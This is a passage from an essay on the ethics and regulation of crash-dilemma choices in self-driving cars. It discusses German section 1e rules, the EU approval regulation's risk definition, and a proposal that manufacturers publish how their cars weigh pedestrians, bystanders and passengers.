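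Bracanović proposes giving cars no rules for choosing one life over another. But if such a car brakes in the three-way case, the crosser still bears the risk, as under fault-first. Bracanović could reply that at least nobody selected the crosser, which would be a reasonable defense of braking as the default. But the engineers who chose that default would still have known who would usually be in front of the car.

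Outsiders might accept personal settings if these led enough people to stop driving, because a pedestrian could be safer among self-driving cars set to favor their occupants than among considerate human drivers. This argument depends on people refusing to use cars with a mandatory setting, and the evidence for that comes from surveys about buying cars. The argument is much weaker for taxis, so the outsiders' complaint is stronger there.

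### What the law requires

Germany took the lead in regulating self-driving cars with an act of 2021, according to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The country's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), sets out the technical requirements in section 1e. As amended up to November 2023, it requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

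- The system aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system considers how important each is, and human life comes first.
- If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system doesn't weight them further by personal features.

The third condition forbids a car to favor the young or the rich, as the German commission had recommended. The list leaves out the commission's rule against sacrificing people who aren't involved. Another part of section 1e does mention them. If a remote supervisor orders a maneuver that would endanger road users or uninvolved people, the car must refuse and stop safely instead.

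None of the three conditions mentions fault. Crossing against a signal is an action, and it would be odd to call it a personal feature, so a literal reading seems to allow, but not require, giving less weight to people who were careless. They also don't specify whether passengers come before pedestrians. All three of our people's rankings could meet the conditions, because none uses age, gender or anything similar, though other German law might well forbid a program that steers at a bystander. Kirchmair refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

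The manufacturer sets the priorities that the law leaves open. It must make a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements of section 1e, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority relies on this declaration when it issues a permit. The car's registered keeper must store data about accidents and near-accidents, including position, speed and acceleration, but the required data doesn't include the priorities that led to a maneuver.

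By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of these vehicles in the European Union, requires manufacturers to show that a driving system is free of unreasonable risk. It defines this as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The definition adds everyone's risk together but sets no rule for dividing it. Suppose human drivers would kill ten occupants and ten pedestrians over some distance. A system that killed two occupants and twelve pedestrians over the same distance would meet the requirement because total deaths would fall from twenty to fourteen, even though more pedestrians would die.

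*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) mentions a report that gave the European Commission twenty recommendations on ethics, on subjects including road safety, fairness and responsibility. It also describes "ethical goal functions", which would set out society's priorities for safe and efficient driving, including when a car should break a road rule. These would give developers something definite to build. They would also make the choice of priorities a public decision, but somebody would still have to decide how much each person's risk counts.

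Lawmakers are still revising these rules. The Commission amended its regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and a German act of May 2026 amended the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on permits for autonomous vehicles.

Manufacturers have been reluctant to take responsibility for the choice. When the German commission was starting its work, Daimler denied that it had decided to put its cars' occupants first. According to Autohub, the company said that neither programmers nor machines may weigh human lives, and that it would implement whatever the law and society accepted. The law that followed ruled out using personal features to set priorities, but largely left companies like Daimler to choose between a person crossing carelessly, a bystander and a passenger. Governments could at least make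 manufacturers publish their priorities along with the declaration. Pedestrians would then know how a car weighs the risk to them, even if people hadn't agreed on the right ranking.
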